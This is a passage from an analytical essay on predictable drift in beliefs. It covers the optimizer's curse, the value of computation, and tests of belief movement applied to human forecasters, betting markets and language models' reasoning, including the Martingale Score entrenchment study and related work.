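*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction removes the bias only if the prior is right. If the first three designs would all save exactly £5 million and the engineer still uses a fraction of 1/2, her highest corrected estimate will average £5.42 million, leaving half of the original disappointment. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical analysis, which roughly means learning the spread of the true values from the estimates themselves. If 30 estimates vary no more than their errors alone would cause, the true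 values are probably close together, and the engineer should move every estimate nearly all the way to the average. Three estimates would give her little idea of the spread.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* objects that these Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic. It concerns choices between charitable projects whose effects nobody understands well, where any precise prior would be largely invented. This is a good reason to distrust the exact size of a correction but a weaker reason to make none, because the engineer knows that her best estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. By the rule for partial corrections, any reduction smaller than twice the true bias will help.

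### What thinking is worth when no change is expected

A reasoner who has already adopted every change she can foresee expects further thought, on average, to leave her credences where they are. She may still have good reason to keep thinking. Savage's bettor had such a reason, because computing a digit of pi was worth 90 cents to him.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this precise in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. They define the value of a computation as how much it is expected to improve the reasoner's decision, minus the loss from the time it takes. Liu (1999) explains in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* that, on their account, a computation is not worth doing if this loss outweighs its gain or if it cannot change what the reasoner does.

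Suppose the engineer knows that design A will save £10 million and estimates that design B will save £9 million. She can make a longer calculation for B before she chooses. The table shows four possible forecasts of what that calculation will do, in millions of pounds and before subtracting its cost:

| Estimate for B afterwards | Average change | Expected saving from the design she then chooses | Gain over choosing A now |
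|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 9.8 or 8.2, equally likely | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 9.8 for certain | +0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 for certain | +3 | 12 | 2 |

When the estimate might reach 15, she expects no drift but gains 2.5, because she can switch to B if the estimate rises and keep A if it falls. The calculation is worthless when the estimate will go to either 9.8 or 8.2, or when she foresees a rise to 9.8, because she will choose A regardless. When she foresees a rise to 12, she gains 2, but she can get that gain without the calculation by adopting 12 as her estimate and choosing B now. The calculation is worth doing only for the part of its result that she can't foresee.

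These figures assume that each later estimate is right on average, which an absence of drift does not guarantee. Suppose the later estimates tend to be too extreme, so that B saves 12 on average when the estimate is 15, and 6 when it is 3. The engineer still expects no change on average from her current estimate of 9. But if she switches to B only when the estimate is 15, she will save 11 on average, so the calculation is worth 1 instead of 2.5. Like Persi's listener, she needs to allow for later overconfidence as well as for drift.

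Calculating the value of a computation also takes computation. Choosing computations optimally is intractable, according to *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), which instead uses a method that learns an approximate rule from experience. The method uses the fact that the value of a sequence of computations lies between two quantities that are easier to estimate: the value of taking one more step and then acting, and the value of having perfect information. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes a program that uses incomplete knowledge of its own problem-solving performance to set how much effort it spends before acting, and applies this approach to high-stakes medical decisions. Such a program needs a record of its own past work, as the teacher did.

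Suppose the person who said 60% thinks that an hour's thought is equally likely to take her to 95% or 65%, and trusts either result. Someone offers her a ticket for 75 cents that pays $1 if her claim is true. If she stays at 60%, she will turn it down and gain nothing. If she moves to 80%, the average of the two results, she will buy it now for an expected gain of 5 cents. If she can think for the hour first, she will buy it only if she reaches 95%. That gives her an even chance of an expected 20-cent gain, or 10 cents on average. She should therefore move to 80% now whether or not she can think first, and think for the hour only if it costs her less than the extra 5 cents she expects to gain from it.

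## Tests for predictable drift in people and language models

The teacher with 200 marked proofs could find her bias because she eventually learned which proofs were correct. Other tests of drift need only a record of the credences as they change.

The simplest test is to average the changes in credence and see whether the result is zero. This misses a lot, because a reasoner who drifts up on half her claims and equally far down on the other half will pass. Two better tests measure how each change relates to the starting credence.

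### Movement and uncertainty

A person with credence p in a claim who is about to become certain whether it is true should expect an average squared change in credence of p(1 − p). Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, extend this to people who learn only part of the answer. They call p(1 − p) the person's uncertainty. For a Bayesian, the expected squared change in credence equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

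Let P be her credence now and P′ her credence at the next step.

1. The squared movement is (P′ − P)², and the fall in uncertainty is P(1 − P) − P′(1 − P′).
2. Subtract the second from the first. The squares of P′ cancel, and what remains is (2P − 1)(P − P′).
3. She knows P already, so the average of this is (2P − 1) times the difference between P and her expected P′.
4. If she expects no drift, that difference is zero, so the two sides are equal on average.

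Adding up the steps gives the same result for a whole sequence of credences.

In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a person watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and tracks her credence that both will be heads.

| Tosses | Probability | Her credences | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, then heads | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.3125 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 0.3125 |
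| Tails first | 0.50 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

The identity also holds when the change comes from computation. After five hours of the ten-hour proof search, the mathematician's belief will have risen by 1/2 with probability 0.25 or fallen by 1/6 with probability 0.75, so her expected squared movement is 0.083. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 and will be 0 if she has found the proof and 0.22 if she hasn't. The average is 0.167, so her uncertainty is also expected to fall by 0.083.

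Step 3 of the proof also shows that movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when credences tend to move back towards 1/2, and is smaller than that fall when they tend to move away from 1/2. A person who always goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has an excess of 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04 per claim, so the test would detect her drift given enough claims. But if she always went from 0.50 to 0.75, the first factor would be zero and the test would miss the drift. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge this limitation.

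A reasoner can fail the test on a single sequence of credences. Someone who starts at 0.5 should expect a total movement of at most 0.25, however long she continues. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69, and their simulations suggest that the true 5% threshold is about 1.31. Eight swings between 0.2 and 0.8 would total more than 2.69. There is no corresponding lower limit, because a Bayesian can quite often reach near-certainty in many tiny steps.

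### Forecasters who changed their minds too much

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a forecasting study in which 3,408 volunteers gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers encouraged the volunteers to update often, and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. The data contain 593,218 forecasts. If a forecaster hadn't recorded the outcome, Augenblick and Rabin added it as her final credence.

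At each revision, uncertainty fell by 0.068 on average, while squared movement averaged 0.082. The forecasters therefore moved 20% more than they should have, and 64% of them showed some excess. Excess movement also seems to be a lasting trait. Among forecasters who made an above-average number of forecasts, their excess in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with their excess in the second half.

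Careless reporting could produce the same result. A random error with variance σ² in every reported credence adds 2σ² to the movement at each step and, on average, nothing to the fall in uncertainty. To explain the whole excess, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 for credences near 0.5, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly large. They add that random jumps of that size in a forecaster's real opinion would be a fault in the forecaster rather than a measurement problem.

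The test doesn't identify the cause of the excess. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in a claim and receives a report that is right 80% of the time. The table shows what happens if she takes the square root of either the odds from her old credence or the odds from the report, which gives them too little weight, or squares them, which gives them too much.

| How she updates | Credence if the report supports the claim | Credence if it doesn't | Average later credence |
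|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Too little weight on the old credence | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Too much weight on the report | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Too much weight on the old credence | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Too little weight on the report | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

In the second and third rows, credences drift towards 1/2, which produces excess movement. In the last two, they drift away from it. A forecaster can also show excess movement without making any of these mistakes. If she starts at 0.8 on events of which only 60% happen, and then responds perfectly to the news, her credences will fall on average.

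All of these explanations concern people who are receiving information. News about the events kept arriving between forecasts, and the data don't distinguish revisions that followed news from those that followed only further thought. So although the 20% is good evidence that people's credences drift, it doesn't show how thinking alone affects them.

Augenblick and Rabin also tested prices from Betfair, a betting exchange, on the winners of 286,257 sporting events. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 4.6%, and by only 1.2% once they removed the smallest trades. On this measure at least, it is fair to compare a drift-free reasoner to a deep market.

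### Beliefs that a judge reads from a chain of reasoning

Language models make it possible to study how beliefs change through reasoning alone, without new evidence. A model can write out its reasoning about a question without consulting any outside source, and the text shows its position at each step. *Martingale Score* uses this text to look for what it calls belief entrenchment, a tendency to move further in the direction one already leans.

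The researchers tested six models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from three domains:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket;
- disputed opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it;
- decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

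In the chain-of-thought condition, the model reasoned step by step, leaving a blank line between steps. A second model, normally GPT-4o, acted as judge. It gave a probability for the answer before reading any of the reasoning and another after each step. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the results:

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × credence before the change + error

The slope β₁, called the Martingale Score, should be zero if credences don't drift. It is positive when high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, so opinions spread apart, and negative when opinions draw together.

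Each domain had 18 chain-of-thought settings, which combined six models with three prompt conditions: a system prompt telling the model to argue only for its existing belief, one telling it to be critical of that belief, and no system prompt. In another 18 settings per domain, two copies of the same model debated the question from opposite sides.

| Domain | Method | Positive slopes | Positive and statistically significant | Average slope |
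|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Chain of thought | 18 of 18 | 15 | 0.037 |
| r/ChangeMyView | Chain of thought | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0.103 |
| Paper review | Chain of thought | 15 of 18 | 15 | 0.057 |
| Forecasting | Debate | 6 of 18 | 0 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | Debate | 17 of 18 | 4 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | Debate | 18 of 18 | 11 | 0.143 |

Of the 54 chain-of-thought slopes, 51 were positive. The three negative slopes all came from paper review under the prompt to argue one side. *Martingale Score* gives the average for paper review as 0.086, but this figure averages the slopes' absolute values. With the signs included, the average is 0.057.

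These slopes are per step of reasoning. With a slope of 0.037, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains only 0.015 more in one step than a claim that starts at 0.4. If the slope stayed the same for ten steps, the gap between the two would grow from 0.40 to about 0.58.

Asking models to think critically made little difference. Across all settings, the average score was 0.072 with the critical prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the one-sided prompt. The choice of model mattered more. DeepSeek R1, the only model trained with reinforcement learning specifically to reason, scored markedly lower than the others.

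The results for debate are mixed. *Martingale Score* concludes from a regression over all the data that debate reduces entrenchment. Debate does seem to reduce it in forecasting, where no slope under debate differed significantly from zero, but in paper review the slopes were more than twice as large under debate as under chain of thought.

The measured probabilities may also not be the reasoner's own beliefs. The judge is told to give its own probability, as an independent observer who has read the reasoning so far. If the reasoning presents only the arguments for one side, a reader who recognised this would discount them, and her credence would not drift. A positive slope might therefore reflect a judge that one-sided arguments sway too easily, and not only a reasoner that produces them. GPT-4o's ratings had correlations between 0.72 and 0.88 with those of three other models and two people,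 so different readers evidently react to the text in much the same way. This doesn't show that their reactions match any credence the reasoner would have acted on.

### Entrenchment and accuracy

If the drift reflects bad reasoning, it should occur alongside bad answers. *Martingale Score* checks this with the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of forecasts. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

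Among the forecasting settings, those with larger slopes had worse Brier scores. For chain of thought, the fitted line rises from just under 0.25 at a slope of zero to above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the models were about as accurate as that throughout, and the more entrenched ones were less accurate. The study does not demonstrate a link for paper review, and suggests that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard of truth.

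The comparison uses the absolute size of the slope, so it links bad forecasts with drift in either direction. It also compares different settings rather than varying the drift alone, so a prompt to argue one side could increase the slope and separately damage the forecasts. The researchers found that the association remained when they controlled for the prompt, model, domain and reasoning method. This makes a common cause less likely, but a comparison of this kind still doesn't justify their description of the link as causal.

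### What a slope can prove

A slope other than zero shows that the starting and later credences are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

Suppose a reasoner's first guesses are too timid, so that their distance from 1/2 is a tenth smaller than her evidence justifies. She says 0.86 when her evidence justifies a credence of 0.90, and 0.23 when it justifies 0.20. After thinking, she reaches calibrated credences whose average is the credence her evidence justified at the start. On average, then, thinking multiplies her distance from 1/2 by 1/0.9, which is a change of 0.11 × (first guess − 0.5). Her Martingale Score is therefore 0.11, higher than the average in any of the chain-of-thought rows, even though her thinking only corrected the timidity of her first guesses.

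A second reasoner has calibrated first guesses and then talks herself into something stronger, increasing her distance from 1/2 by the same factor. Her credences are identical to the first reasoner's. Only the answers distinguish them:

| First guess | Later credence | Share of claims true if the first guess was timid | Share true if the later credence is overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.90 | 90% | 86% |
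| 0.68 | 0.70 | 70% | 68% |
| 0.23 | 0.20 | 20% | 23% |

Both of them violate the norm for many claims, since moving a little further from 1/2 is a correction that takes almost no computation. But the slope alone doesn't show whether a reasoner should adopt later credences sooner, as the first should, or stop adopting them, as the second should.

For the models, the evidence is mixed. The link with worse Brier scores suggests overconfidence, because timid first guesses would not explain bad final forecasts. But *Martingale Score* also reports a small tendency for reasoning to bring credences closer to the truth, as one would expect if some of the first guesses were timid. The slopes are also averages over all the steps. If a model corrected its timidity entirely in the first of ten steps, a slope of 0.11 in that step would average out at about 0.01, so timidity could explain the larger scores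 only if it was corrected gradually.

The slope also doesn't measure drift that is the same at every starting point. If a reasoner raises all her credences by 0.10, whether they start at 0.2 or 0.8, then β₀ is 0.10 and β₁ is zero. The person who said 60% and expected 80% would have a Martingale Score of zero if she underrated every claim by the same 20 points. A score of zero is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the absence of drift.

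Errors of measurement push the slope down. If the judge's reading of a starting credence happens to be too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and this looks like a fall from a high credence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* works out the size of the effect. For a reasoner with no drift at all, the measured slope will be

−σ²/(V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true credences and σ² is the variance of the error. If the true credences have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors one of 0.05, this is −0.0025/0.065, or about −0.04.

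Noise of this kind can't have created the positive slopes in *Martingale Score*, but it may have made them look smaller. With the same figures, a measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.08. However, the formula assumes that the errors at successive steps are independent, and the judge assigned all the probabilities for a chain of reasoning at once. If it misread every step in the same direction, the errors would mostly cancel when one probability is subtracted from the next, and the bias would be smaller.

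### Newer models, with new data at each step

The biochemical study applied both tests to more recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each had to find the best option in a large set, such as the combination of ligand, base, solvent, concentration and temperature that gives a chemical reaction its highest yield. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a batch of experiments and then saw the results. A judge model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that the tested model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination.

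To remove the effect of noise, the researchers replaced the starting credence in the slope calculation with the credence from one round earlier. If b₀, b₁ and b₂ are the measured credences from three successive rounds, the corrected slope is the covariance of b₂ − b₁ with b₀, divided by the covariance of b₁ with b₀. The error in b₀ is independent of the errors in the other two, so it no longer creates a false relationship. When they tested this on a simulated Bayesian with noise added to its credences, the uncorrected slope was −0.035, which wrongly suggested overreaction, and the corrected slope was 0.002. They made a similar correction to Augenblick and Rabin's measure.

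After both corrections, the language models still had negative slopes and excess movement in every round, whether or not the prompt revealed any chemistry. The researchers conclude that the models overreact to new data. The models' beliefs moved roughly three times as much in response to the first results as to later ones.

This is the opposite of entrenchment, but it doesn't contradict the earlier finding. The models in *Martingale Score* received no new data, whereas here new data arrived in every round, as it did for the human forecasters. A model could give too much weight both to its own arguments and to new experimental results. The two studies also used different models, questions and definitions of belief, so they don't show whether newer models have become less entrenched when they reason without new data.

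Overconfident first guesses can produce a negative slope without any overreaction, just as timid ones can produce the positive slope taken as a sign of entrenchment. If a model began with too much confidence in a remembered ligand and then gave each result its proper weight, its high credences would also fall. The large first update fits this explanation about as well as it fits overreaction. Overconfident starting credences explain the excess in later rounds less naturally, because the data should have outweighed them by then.

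### Repeated answers without reasoning

Other tests of language models rely on how a model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before, including the model's own earlier output. These tests involve no reasoning about a question.

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question several times in a row and gives answer A a probability of 0.60. It draws its first answer at random according to its probabilities. The draw contains no information about the question, so if the model's probabilities are coherent, its probability for A on the second answer should still average 0.60. That probability might be 0.65 if the first answer was A and 0.525 if it wasn't, since 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.525 = 0.60. If the two values were 0.75 and 0.55, the average would be 0.67, and the model's beliefs would have drifted merely because it had answered once.

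In 2024, Falck and colleagues ran a test of this kind on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. *From Drift to Coherence* recounts that they used artificial data, such as sequences of zeros and ones with an unknown frequency, and found that the models of the time violated the martingale property. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian in general.

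*From Drift to Coherence* applies the test to ordinary questions, mostly using two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. A multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, so the researchers could read each answer's exact probability from the model without a judge. On one question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled.

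The researchers compare this to a warm-up period and suggest that the model can gauge its uncertainty from a run of earlier answers. They found two ways to shorten the warm-up. One was to ask the model the question several separate times and put those answers in the prompt before the run began. The other was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. Both reduced the drift, and the training reduced it more.

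It would be natural to treat the settled probabilities as what the model believed all along, and the researchers do describe them as its true belief. Their accuracy figures make this hard to accept. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly by each method:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC (school science) | TinyMMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
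| Asking once, in the usual way | 78.0 | 80.5 | 61.2 |
| A long run of answers | 50.0 | 62.6 | 46.0 |
| A long run after five separate answers | 78.0 | 80.7 | 61.2 |

Without the separate answers to start from, the model settled on probabilities that were much less accurate than its answer to a single question. The instructions may be part of the reason, since they asked for a run of answers and showed a sample run containing several different letters. A reasoner who foresaw this drift, like the person about to take LSQ, would have had no reason to adopt the credence she predicted. Adopting the final probabilities at once would have made her much less accurate.
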